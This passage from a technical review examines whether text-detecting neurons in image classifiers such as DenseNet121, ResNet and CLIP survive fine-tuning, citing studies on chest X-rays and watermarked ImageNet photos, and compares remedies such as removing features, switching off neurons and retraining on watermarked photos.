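The Chinese detector is much less likely to have survived because it was useful. CheXpert's X-rays come from a Californian hospital and should almost never contain Chinese characters, so detecting them has no obvious benefit. If unit 768 responds only to Chinese, its survival suggests that fine-tuning can leave a detector in place even when it doesn't help with the new task.

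But if it responds to dense strokes or to writing in general, the "L", "R" and "PORTABLE" on the X-rays could also have helped preserve it. Fine lines in the X-rays, such as wires and tubes, might have helped too.

### Later studies

No replication of the CheXpert experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest later study, *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024), compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. The researchers fine-tuned both kinds to find lung masses, after adding a small tag with letters to some of the training images that showed a mass. In the test set, they put the tag only on images without a mass, so a network that relied on it would give the wrong answer.

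The ImageNet networks relied on the tag more than the RadImageNet networks did. On CT scans, as the tag became a more reliable clue in training, the ImageNet networks' AUC on this test fell from 0.84 to 0.02, while the RadImageNet networks' AUC fell to 0.22. An AUC of 0.02 means the network almost always gave a healthy scan with a tag a higher score than a scan with a mass. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet learn to detect letters because letters help them recognise classes such as computer keyboards.

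This explanation is plausible, but two of the study's other results weaken it. Networks that started from random weights did about as badly on the CT scans as the ImageNet networks, so a network can learn to use a tag without letter detectors from pretraining. The ImageNet networks also relied more on cues unrelated to letters, such as slight smoothing of the image and the patient's gender, so they may be more prone to shortcuts in general. The study did not examine individual neurons.

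PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* reports that the model treated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar because both contained text-like annotations. A classifier trained on its features wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative X-rays from one source. Text therefore influenced the model after fine-tuning. Without a test of the original CLIP on the same X-rays, it is unclear whether this influence survived from the original training or came from the radiology images.

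In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied another medical CLIP model using X-rays from two brands of scanner. Images from one brand have an "R" in the corner. To find out where shortcuts arise, the researchers trained a small classifier to detect collapsed lungs after each block of the frozen image encoder. The classifiers' confidence rose early in the network, which could mean that the model was responding to differences in image noise between the scanners, but the researchers could not rule out the "R". Only four of the test X-rays from the brand with the "R" showed a collapsed lung, too few to settle the question.

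### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could find out why the detectors survive by training DenseNet121 in three ways, with several runs of each:

| Starting weights | Training X-rays | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original CheXpert | How much the detectors usually change |
| ImageNet | CheXpert with all text painted over | Whether the detectors need text in the new data to survive |
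| Random | Original CheXpert | Whether X-rays alone can produce letter detectors |

If side markers preserve unit 427, its AUC should fall further when the network trains on X-rays without text. If fine-tuning simply doesn't change the unit much, its AUC should be about the same with both sets of X-rays. Unit 768 would serve as a comparison, because it responds only to Chinese and removing Latin letters should make little difference to it.

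After each run, the researchers should test all 1,024 neurons with both scripts, on photos and on X-rays. They could also measure how much each neuron *k* has changed in general by calculating the correlation between its activations before and after fine-tuning on the same images:

$$r_k = \text{corr}\big(f_k^{\text{before}}(x),\ f_k^{\text{after}}(x)\big)$$

If *r* is 0.9 for the script detectors and 0.3 for a typical neuron, the script detectors are unusually persistent. If *r* is 0.9 for nearly all neurons, fine-tuning has changed little in this layer.

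To test whether the detectors affect diagnoses, the researchers could add or swap markers on X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and record how much each neuron's activation changes. This change and the neuron's weights together show how much of the marker's effect on each diagnosis passes through that neuron. If unit 427 accounted for only 10% of the effect on "pneumonia", the network would depend on the marker mostly through other neurons.

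## Why would fine-tuning leave a script detector in place?

Fine-tuning changes a network only through the errors it makes on the new training images. If these images contain no writing, nothing directly pushes a script detector to change, so it can stay in the network even if it is useless for the new task. This is exactly true of a simple linear model but only roughly true of a deep network. Studies of other learned cues have found that they survive fine-tuning in some cases but not in others.

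### A weight that gets no update

Consider a single unit that multiplies each input $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability *p* for one of two classes. The training rule is the same as for an ImageNet classifier's output weights, so the gradient for each weight is the error times the input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p - y)\,x_k$$

Here *y* is 1 if the photo belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Suppose one input measures writing, pretraining has given it a weight of 2.0, and none of the new photos contain writing. The input is then 0 for every photo, so the gradient for its weight is also 0, however wrong the predictions are, and the weight is still 2.0 after 10,000 steps.

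Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, the weight after 10,000 steps is

$$2.0 \times (1 - 0.001 \times 0.01)^{10{,}000} \approx 1.81$$

Weight decay is similarly slow in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP for about 400,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell gradually. At these settings, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 18% of its value.

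*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for combinations of inputs. Each update is a multiple of a training image, so the weights cannot change in any direction perpendicular to all the new images. Such directions must exist if there are fewer images than inputs. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and many small datasets have far fewer images than that. But the feature layer of DenseNet121 has only 1,024 channels, and CheXpert has more than 220,000 training X-rays. In that case, the argument works only if the images lack the feature.

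Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, extend the argument to a network with two linear layers. A matrix *B* turns the image *x* into features, and an output layer *v* turns the features into a prediction, $v^{\top}Bx$. If the rows of *X* are the training images and *Y* contains the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error for the feature layer is

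$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

For any direction *u* perpendicular to all the training images, $Xu = 0$, so the gradient doesn't change $Bu$, the features' response to *u*. If *u* is the pattern that writing adds to an image, the features respond to writing exactly as they did before fine-tuning.

The output layer still changes, however, so the same response can have a different effect on the prediction. The output layer adapts to features that have changed for images like the training data but not for unfamiliar ones, and Kumar and colleagues prove that this mismatch causes errors on the unfamiliar images.

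This also means that a script detector can survive without influencing the new predictions. A new output layer usually starts with small random weights. If the detector's activation is zero on all the new images, its weights in that layer stay at their starting values, apart from weight decay. With 1,024 features, a common default keeps the starting weights between −0.031 and 0.031. If writing in an image raised the detector's activation by 3, this would change a logit by less than 0.1.

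### Why a deep network is different

A script detector in a late layer gets its inputs from earlier neurons, which may respond to thin lines, corners or strong contrast. X-rays and photos of birds contain these features even if they contain no writing, so fine-tuning on such images can change the earlier neurons and the detector's own weights on those neurons.

Normalisation can change activations even when the weights stay the same. Many convolutional networks subtract a channel's average from its activation and divide the result by the channel's standard deviation, and they usually update both figures during fine-tuning. Suppose writing gives a channel a raw value of 4. If the channel has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on photos, the normalised value is 2. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.25 on the new images, the normalised value is 14. A detector that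 combines this channel with others would then depend on it much more. Salman and colleagues let these figures change even in their experiments with a frozen backbone, so a detector in a "frozen" network can still change.

Features also overlap, so training that changes a unit's response to one feature can change its response to another. Suppose the directions for writing and fur have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and a unit's response to writing is 2.0. If training on animal photos reduces the unit's response to fur by moving its weights a distance of 3 against the fur direction, its response to writing falls by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, to 1.4. This overlap especially matters for CLIP's region neurons. Training on photos of temples could change a neuron for China, including its response to Chinese characters, even if none of the photos contain writing.

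The training algorithm can make small overlaps more important. Morelli and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can therefore move about as far as one with a large gradient, although a weight whose gradient is exactly zero changes only through weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves the features of a real network. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise 17 groups of animals and tested it on kinds that were not in the training data. For bears, the training photos showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test photos showed brown bears and polar bears. As predicted, the features moved less for the new kinds, but still 89% as far (an average distance of 0.0167, compared with 0.0188 for the familiar kinds). Brown bears look much like black bears, so this result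 doesn't show how far the features would move for images of writing.

Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network reduced both distances to about 0.001. The new output layer starts full fine-tuning with useful weights, so its early errors disrupt the backbone less. A script detector should be more likely to survive this procedure.

### No text, harmless text and useful text

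How fine-tuning changes a detector should depend on whether the new images contain writing and whether the writing helps predict the class. The table illustrates this with the unit whose text weight is 2.0. The text input is 1 for photos with writing and 0 for the rest, and the other inputs do not affect the score. Half of the photos in the last two rows have writing. The learning rate is 0.001, and there is no decay.

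| New training photos | Text weight after 10,000 steps | Prediction for a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 2.00 | The detector mostly remains, but its influence may be small |
| Text equally common in both classes | 0.66 | The network relies less on text, but the detector may remain |
| Text only in the class that the weight supports | 2.48 | The detector remains or becomes stronger |

With harmless text, the unit initially gives every photo with writing a probability of 0.88, although only half of these photos belong to the class. The average error of 0.38 pushes the weight towards zero. A deep network can correct the same error in its output layer by giving the detector equal weights for all classes. The detector then raises every logit by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities. The detector also stops receiving a training signal, so training no longer pushes it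 to stop responding to writing. Harmless text should therefore reduce reliance on a detector more reliably than it removes the detector.

When text in the images helps predict the class, fine-tuning can preserve an old script detector or create a new one. If text goes with the opposite class in the new data, the detector's output weight should change sign, but detecting text remains just as useful. Finding a detector after such fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it survived from pretraining.

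Both script detectors persisted in the CheXpert experiment. Unit 768 belongs in the first row if it responds only to Chinese. Unit 427 belongs in one of the other two rows, depending on whether the letters on the X-rays help predict disease.

### Do planted cues survive?

To test persistence, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photos. They trained a ResNet18 on the altered dataset, then retrained it for other tasks whose photos had no square. They then counted how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. As a control, they did the same with networks pretrained on unaltered photos, because the square can also cause errors by covering part of the object.

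The square caused more errors in networks pretrained on the altered photos, across a range of new tasks. The effect persisted after full fine-tuning, though it was weaker than with a frozen backbone. Adding the square to more of the pretraining photos made the original network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently increase the effect after retraining.

The square probably influences the new predictions through features that the new task also uses. If it activates dog features, for example, a new output layer that relies on those features will respond to it too. This overlap makes a cue more likely to change during fine-tuning, but it also lets the cue affect the new classes.

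When the square appeared equally often in all classes of the new training data, full fine-tuning removed the effect, but retraining only the output layer did not fully remove it. This fits the prediction for harmless text, though an output layer can't always ignore a cue without also losing useful features.

Gender, a more natural cue, was harder to remove than the yellow square. Salman and colleagues pretrained networks to tell young faces from old ones, using photos in which 80% of the young people were women and 80% of the old people were men. They then retrained the networks on photos with equal numbers of young and old men and women. Even after full fine-tuning, the networks were more sensitive to gender than networks pretrained on balanced photos. Gender affects many of the same parts of a face as age, so it is probably harder to separate from the task than a yellow square. Writing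 on a plain part of a photo seems more like the square in this respect.

The results most relevant to script detectors involve patterns that ImageNet networks learn without tampering. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, but CIFAR-10 has neither. Salman and colleagues overlaid a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle on CIFAR-10's test photos. Networks pretrained on ImageNet chose some classes far more often than others, even after full fine-tuning, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. A pattern can therefore keep influencing a network's predictions after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it.

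But these results after full fine-tuning come from ResNet18. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square experiment with several other architectures, all of them were more resistant after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, though the square still affected them consistently when the backbone was frozen. The persistence found in ResNet18 may therefore not be typical.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found strong persistence after training on a small clean dataset. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photos, in a position that revealed the class, and pretrained ResNet18 networks on collections in which 60 to 90% of photos had the box. They then fine-tuned each network on 2,500 photos without it. These are the results at two learning rates:

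| Photos with box in pretraining | Learning rate | Accuracy without box | Box in correct position | Box in random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Medium | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% |
| 60% | Small | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% |
| 90% | Medium | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% |
| 90% | Small | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% |

The networks could classify most photos without the box, but they usually classified by the box when it was there. Their accuracy on clean photos did not reveal this. A hospital that tested a fine-tuned network only on images without writing could likewise miss its reliance on a script detector.

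At the medium learning rate, the box had less influence after fine-tuning when it had been more common in pretraining, probably because a network that relies heavily on the box learns less about the objects, so fine-tuning has to change it more. When the box was on every pretraining photo, even a small learning rate changed how the network made its predictions. A large learning rate also stopped networks from using the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it can destroy useful features and require almost as much data as training from scratch.

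Training the output layer before the whole network did not solve the problem. When 60% of pretraining photos had the box, accuracy with a randomly placed box was 21.0%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. This makes sense if the procedure preserves most features, desirable or not.

### How much of CLIP changes?

In 2021, OpenAI expected CLIP's biases and associations to remain "whether fine-tuned or used zero-shot" (without further training), but did not base this on an experiment. Some evidence supports the prediction. For example, written labels could still mislead the skin-lesion version of CLIP. Studies of CLIP's features suggest that the outcome depends on how the model is adapted.

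In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after adaptation to 11 tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features, one of which responds to the written word "milk". The adaptation method, MaPLe, leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and trains a few extra tokens that the model processes alongside the image and text.

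Lim and colleagues compared the most active features for each class before and after adaptation. For flower species, an average of 10.81 features per class were highly active both times, 0.01 only before and 0.01 only after, although accuracy rose from 56.3% to 88.1%. Satellite images showed the largest change, with 6.9 features highly active both times, 0.5 only before and 4.1 only after. Adaptation therefore mostly changed how the model used existing features. But the weights were frozen, so the features were likely to persist anyway, and Lim and colleagues did not track the "milk" feature separately.

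Full fine-tuning changes CLIP much more. Morelli and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the original ViT-B/16. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, 16 of which were active for each image. After they fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, only about a fifth of the active features were the same. Another measure of similarity, which ignores rotations and overall scaling, fell from 1.00 to 0.40. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that features survive.

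The loss of information may be smaller than these figures suggest. The autoencoder described the fine-tuned model's output very poorly, so it may have missed features that survived in a different form. Accuracy on other tasks also fell only moderately. Morelli and colleagues cite results for a fine-tuned image encoder used with CLIP's original class descriptions, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.8% to 87.7%. The encoder could not have scored this high if its output had lost most of its connection to the original text encoder. These measurements also don't show what happened to features for writing, which could have changed more or less than the average.

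CLIP did not need to change this much to learn the task. When Morelli and colleagues penalised changes to its output, 67% of the active features stayed the same. ImageNet accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty based on the autoencoder's features preserved 78%, with an accuracy of 82.9%. Developers who use such methods to protect useful abilities will probably also preserve more of CLIP's responses to writing.

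In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers on photos of 200 bird species and on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. Before and after, they used an automatic method to match each neuron to one of 20,000 common English words. Late layers represented fewer concepts after fine-tuning, and concepts unrelated to the new task became less common.

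This conflicts with the simple prediction that unused features stay as they are, but the amount of change varied. On birds, CLIP's late layers shifted strongly towards natural things, while DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled photos changed little. All three changed more on blood cells. CLIP's learning rate was the same as DINOv2's and a tenth of the other transformer's, so learning rate alone does not explain why CLIP changed more on birds. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that CLIP had to adapt more because it was less prepared to distinguish birds.

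The same explanation would fit Lubana and colleagues' networks that had learned little besides the box, and the new features that Lim and colleagues found for satellite images. A detector seems more likely to survive when the pretrained features already suit the new task, but none of these studies tracked script detectors. A neuron can also lose its label because its strongest response has changed, even if it still responds to writing.

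### Does fine-tuning on ImageNet preserve the carton cue?

Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet-W allow a direct comparison between linear probing and fine-tuning. SWAG is a family of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photos. Li and colleagues tested a probed and a fine-tuned version of each network, both trained for the new task on ImageNet:

| SWAG network | Overall loss, probed (points) | Overall loss, fine-tuned (points) | Carton gain, probed (points) | Carton gain, fine-tuned (points) |
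|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 6.5 | 4.5 | 22 | 30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 18 | 24 |
| ViT-L/16 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 6 | 20 |
| ViT-H/14 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 8 | 18 |

The watermark reduced overall accuracy less after fine-tuning than after probing, but it improved carton recognition more. For ViT-H/14, carton accuracy rose by 8 points with probing and 18 with fine-tuning, which is only four and nine photos. The average "carton" probability on the carton photos also rose more in all four fine-tuned networks, which makes the pattern more convincing. The same was true on ImageNetV2.

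ImageNet's own carton photos contain the watermark, so both probing and fine-tuning taught the networks to associate it with cartons. Because the text is useful here, training should strengthen a detector or create one. These results therefore cannot show whether a cue from pretraining survived and became stronger or the networks relearned it.

Another result also suggests that relearning matters. A ResNet-50 backbone was trained on ImageNet photos without labels, using MoCo v3, and then frozen while an output layer was trained with labels. The resulting network's carton gain was 44 points, compared with 40 for a network trained with labels throughout. Since the backbone's training didn't include the label "carton", the output layer must have learned the connection between that label and the backbone's features.

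The other result comes from two models made by averaging fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. The watermark raised their average "carton" probability on carton photos by 23.87 points, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 without further training. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size, but it suggests that much of the association came from fine-tuning on ImageNet.

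Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning the SWAG networks on ImageNet twice, once with all its photos and once without those with Chinese watermarks. If the carton gain remained in the second version, it would have to come from the Instagram photos. If it disappeared, the networks had learned the association from ImageNet, even if they used older script detectors to learn it.

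## Can script detectors be removed or made harmless?

Developers can prevent most of the harm that script detectors do, often without removing the detectors. Retraining only the output layer of a ResNet-50 on watermarked photos reduced the accuracy drop caused by a Chinese watermark from 25 points to 6. Other remedies leave out sensitive features, switch off neurons, or subtract the pattern that writing adds to the features. Some of these remedies also destroy useful responses to text.

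### Leaving out sensitive features

The simplest remedy, for developers who freeze a pretrained backbone and train a new output layer, is to leave out the features most sensitive to Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues tested this on DenseNet161, which has about 2,200 features. They ranked the features by *d*, which is high if a feature either rises or falls when Chinese characters appear. They then trained output layers for the 256 classes of Caltech-256, leaving out between none and half of the features, starting with the most sensitive.

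Leaving out the top 0.5%, or about 11 features, greatly reduced the new logits' sensitivity to Chinese characters. Leaving out up to 10%, or about 220 features, did not significantly affect accuracy.

The experiment also shows that new classes can inherit sensitivity to added characters from a frozen backbone. The characters change the features exactly as in the original network, and training on Caltech-256 sets only the weights from the features to the new logits. Leaving out a feature removes its contribution for every class. A detector that never responded to the new photos would have kept its small starting weights. The sensitivity of the new logits therefore suggests that the detectors respond to something in Caltech-256's photos, perhaps writing or thin lines.

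Bykov and colleagues did not run a control that left out the same number of random features. Leaving out 11 random features of 2,200 would probably make little difference, but leaving out 220 might. They measured how well the logits separate photos with characters from photos without them, but they also did not measure how many wrong predictions the characters cause.

Removing script detectors or making them harmless may not work if a developer fine-tunes the whole network afterwards. The earlier layers still respond to strokes, so other features could learn to detect writing if doing so helps with the new task. It would be safer to test again for features that respond to writing after fine-tuning.

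### Switching off neurons

Switching off a neuron affects every class, including those for which it is useful. VGG-16 still recognised the watermarked safe with 20 channels switched off, but one of them, channel 361, also helps it recognise spider webs and pumas. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* therefore warns that removing such channels completely could harm other classes, and suggests correcting only the affected classes. It also mentions another example that depended strongly on a spurious cue, so the result for one safe may not be typical.

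If the neuron is in the feature layer, a developer can easily correct a single class, for example by setting the neuron's weight for "safe" to zero while keeping its weight for "spider web". This is harder for channel 361, which is in an earlier layer, because later layers mix its output with that of other channels.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) tested removing neurons from a network that had learned to rely on written words. The paper presents MILAN, a program that describes a neuron in words, based on the image regions that activate it most. The researchers trained a new ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the photos. On test photos with class names chosen at random, most of them wrong, the network was 58.8% accurate, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text.

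MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers removed these units one by one, starting with those whose removal did the least harm to accuracy on validation photos. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading photos by 4.9 points, or 44% of the gap. When they sorted all units the same way, regardless of their descriptions, the gain was less than one point, so the descriptions helped find the right neurons.

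The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used photos with misleading names to decide when to stop removing neurons. When they made that decision without such photos, the gain was 3.1 points. The order of removal may also have limited the gain. The validation photos came from the training data, so about half of them presumably had the correct name on them. Removing a neuron that the network used for reading would lower accuracy on these photos, so the method would remove that neuron late.

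### Removing a direction

Writing in an image can also change many neurons slightly, so switching off a few leaves most of the effect in place. Anders and colleagues therefore correct a direction in activation space. Their method, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), has one version that retrains the network and another, P-ClArC, that does not.

P-ClArC first trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of photos with the cue from those without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction *v*. An extra step in the network then moves every photo's activations *x* along this direction to the average position *z* of clean photos:

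$$h(x) = x - v\,(v^{\top}x - v^{\top}z)$$

Suppose there are two neurons, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the clean average along *v* is 1. A clean photo has activations (2, 1), and a watermark changes them to (5, 5). The watermarked photo's position along *v* is 7, so the correction subtracts 6*v* and gives (1.4, 0.2). The clean photo's position is 2, so the correction subtracts *v* and also gives (1.4, 0.2). The watermark no longer has any effect, but the correction has changed the clean photo too. If *v* is (1, 0), the correction resets the first neuron to its clean average.

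Retraining is unnecessary if clean photos hardly vary along *v*. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that, in a simple case with two classes, a classifier that uses the cue and one that ignores it can make identical predictions on photos without the cue.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on several cues in ImageNet, including the mannequin heads in photos of stoles. When they added the mannequin direction to the activations in an intermediate layer of VGG-16, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale where each photo's largest score is 1. P-ClArC raised it to 0.87. This is weak evidence that the method removes real mannequin heads, because the researchers added and removed the same direction. If $h$ is the correction, $x$ the activations and $v$ the mannequin direction, then $h(x +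 \lambda v) = h(x)$ for any number $\lambda$, so the correction had to cancel what they had added. P-ClArC also barely changed the scores of unaltered photos, which is a more useful result.

The correction can do more harm when the cue's direction overlaps with useful features. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found such an overlap in a ResNet18 for skin lesions, where the cues included plasters and pen marks. It proposes applying P-ClArC only under certain conditions, so that clean images keep their useful features. Its experiments used skin lesions and artificial pictures of birds, not watermarks.

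### Which direction should be removed?

The direction that best detects writing is not necessarily the best one to remove. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared 16 ways of finding a direction, using the final features of frozen models and English class names as watermarks. They subtracted each photo's component along the direction and measured how much of the watermark's harm remained. These are the results for four of the methods on SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does:

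| How the direction was found | Harm remaining, "husky" on cats | Harm remaining, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 39% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 49% | 66% |
| Difference between the averages with and without text | 11% | 19% |
| Main direction of change within pairs of photos | 4% | 15% |

The first two methods train a classifier to detect the watermark. They detected it better than the last method, which was not much better than guessing. But the last method reduced the harm most, and it did not lower accuracy on photos without text.

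Geometry can explain this. Suppose writing shifts a photo's features by a vector *s*, at an angle θ to the direction removed. The remaining shift has length

$$\lVert s - (v^{\top}s)\,v \rVert = \lVert s \rVert \sin\theta$$

If the cosine of θ is 0.6, then 80% of the shift remains. Training a classifier finds the direction that best separates photos with text from photos without it. This may differ from the main direction of the shift if ordinary photos vary a lot along that main direction. Comparing the same photo with and without text gives the shift itself.

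The test involved few photos. The watermark had caused only eight errors for cats and six for goldfish, so the best direction left about one goldfish error. The test also does not show whether the method would work for a Chinese watermark, which does not have to name a class.

### Correcting only the "carton" score

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* describes a remedy that changes the score of a single class. It looks for groups of directions, or subspaces, that contribute to the class for different reasons. The contribution of subspace *k* is

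$$R_k = (U_k^{\top}a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}c)$$

where *a* is the vector of activations, *c* measures how strongly the class score depends on each activation, and $U_k$ selects the subspace. A subspace therefore needs both high activations and an influence on the score to make a large contribution.

The researchers divided an intermediate layer of VGG-16 into four subspaces for "carton". A person looking at the heatmaps could see that one subspace responded to the Chinese watermark. The remedy subtracts from the "carton" logit only the part of this subspace's contribution that exceeds its average on carton training photos. It keeps the average because the subspace also contains some legitimate evidence.

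They tested this on cartons and four classes that VGG-16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the photos without cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction regained 3.6 percentage points, and retraining the last layer on watermarked photos regained 4.8. ImageNet has 50 validation photos per class, or 250 for the five classes, so the two remedies differ by about three photos.

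The correction requires no artificial watermarks or retraining. It also leaves the other 999 logits unchanged, so text can still count as evidence for "book jacket". But a watermark can also still raise the score for "broom", so a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each affected class.

### Retraining on watermarked photos

A watermark stops being a clue to the class if it is equally common in all classes, and the retraining version of ClArC uses this idea. Anders and colleagues cut the Chinese watermark out of a carton photo, added it to training photos of other classes and continued to train VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes. The network then did clearly better on watermarked validation photos than one that had received the same extra training without added watermarks, and its accuracy on the original photos did not visibly drop. The method brought no visible improvement for the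 small Alibaba watermark, which had done little harm before the retraining.

Li and colleagues also added Chinese watermarks to random training photos, but they retrained only the output layer of a ResNet-50. They compared this with ordinary retraining and with methods that target two other spurious cues, texture and background. They measured reliance on texture with photos redrawn in other artistic styles, and reliance on background with photos given backgrounds from other classes.

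| Change to the training photos | Accuracy | Loss with watermark (points) | Net gain in cartons recognised, out of 50 | Loss with new texture (points) | Loss with new background (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 25.4 | 15 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark added | 76.3% | 5.8 | 7 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture changed | 75.9% | 25.9 | 18 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background changed | 76.0% | 25.0 | 18 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
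| All three, with Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 5 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Adding watermarks prevented more than three quarters of the loss, although every script detector in the backbone stayed unchanged. This also helps explain why the watermark harms ResNet-50 so much. A new output layer cannot restore information about the objects that the characters have hidden or destroyed, so such damage can account for at most about 6 of the 25 points. The rest must come from how the original output layer uses the features.

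The watermark still helped the network recognise seven more cartons, possibly because adding watermarks at random weakens their correlation with cartons but does not remove it. Suppose 40% of carton photos and no other photos have a watermark, and the training program adds one to half of all photos. Then 70% of carton photos (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) and 50% of other photos have one. Adding watermarks to other classes at a higher rate than to cartons could make the shares equal.

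Li and colleagues chose the added watermark to counter the one in their test. A network trained this way might do worse on watermarks that differ in size, position or script.

### When one fix strengthens another cue

Reducing one spurious cue can make a network rely more on another, which Li and colleagues compare to the game Whac-A-Mole. In the table, changing textures or backgrounds raised the carton gain from 15 photos to 18, but a difference of three photos is weak evidence by itself. The effect was larger in a ResNet-50 trained entirely on redrawn photos, which had a carton gain of 26, compared with 20 for the standard network. Li and colleagues suggest that redrawing a photo keeps the watermark visible or even makes it stand out more.

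Their strongest evidence comes from artificial pictures of cars, with either a city or a country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. After ordinary training, an unusual background lowered accuracy by about 15 points and an unusual object by about 11. One method used labels for the second object to choose a balanced set of training pictures. It eliminated the drop in accuracy from unusual objects but increased the drop from unusual backgrounds to 60 points. It also discarded most of the pictures, which may have made the problem worse.

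Last Layer Ensemble is Li and colleagues' remedy for several cues at once. It trains one output layer on ordinary photos and one for each kind of altered photo. Another small classifier estimates how the current photo has been altered, and the method combines the logits accordingly:

$$z_c(x) = \sum_m p(m \mid x)\; z_c^{(m)}(x)$$

Here *m* is the type of alteration, $p(m \mid x)$ is its estimated probability, and $z_c^{(m)}$ is the logit from the output layer trained on that type. For a watermarked photo, most of the weight should go to the layer trained on watermarked photos.

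In the experiments with a frozen backbone, the method's extra classifier needs features that respond to watermarks in order to recognise a watermarked photo. When Li and colleagues removed this classifier and averaged the output layers, the loss with a watermark rose from 6.2 to 17.8 points. Deleting the script detectors first could therefore make this remedy less effective.

On the pictures of cars, Last Layer Ensemble reduced the losses from unusual backgrounds and objects to 2.1 and 2.7 points. With a newer ImageNet backbone, a ViT-B/16 first trained to fill in hidden parts of photos, it reduced the loss caused by a watermark from 4.6 to 2.5 points and the carton gain from 12 photos to three. But the method only protects against cues that the developer already knows about and can imitate in training photos.

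### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends mainly on whether the new task needs text:

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Work required | Effect on useful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out sensitive features | Which script to test | Test each feature and train a new output layer | All classes lose these features |
| Switch off text neurons | That text is a problem | Describe and test the neurons | All classes lose these neurons |
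| Remove a direction | Examples with and without the cue | Calculate the direction, with no retraining | All classes lose information along it |
| Subtract a subspace | Which class is affected | Analyse the class and inspect heatmaps | Only that class changes |
| Add watermarks in training | What the watermark looks like | Retrain at least the output layer | Text can still help classes it belongs to |
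| Last Layer Ensemble | Every cue to be countered | Train several output layers and a classifier | Text can still help classes it belongs to |

For a task without useful text, such as identifying birds, leaving out a few sensitive features is easy and probably does little harm. It could do more harm in a system that sorts books or packaged food, where the same Latin detector may respond to both a title and a seller's web address. Average accuracy may not reveal the damage. If three of 256 equally common classes each lost 30 percentage points, the average would fall by less than 0.4 points, so a developer should check the classes that depend on text separately.

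The conflict is more serious for CLIP because it can read. Switching off the text heads of one CLIP model protected it against misleading words but also made it much worse at identifying printed words. If users need both this protection and the ability to read, changing the training data is more promising than removing the features.

Chest X-rays need a similar compromise. Doctors need the "L" and "R" markers, but a marker's style can reveal which hospital took the X-ray. During training, a developer could redraw each marker in a random style without changing its letter. The network could still learn which side is which, but the style would no longer help it predict the diagnosis.
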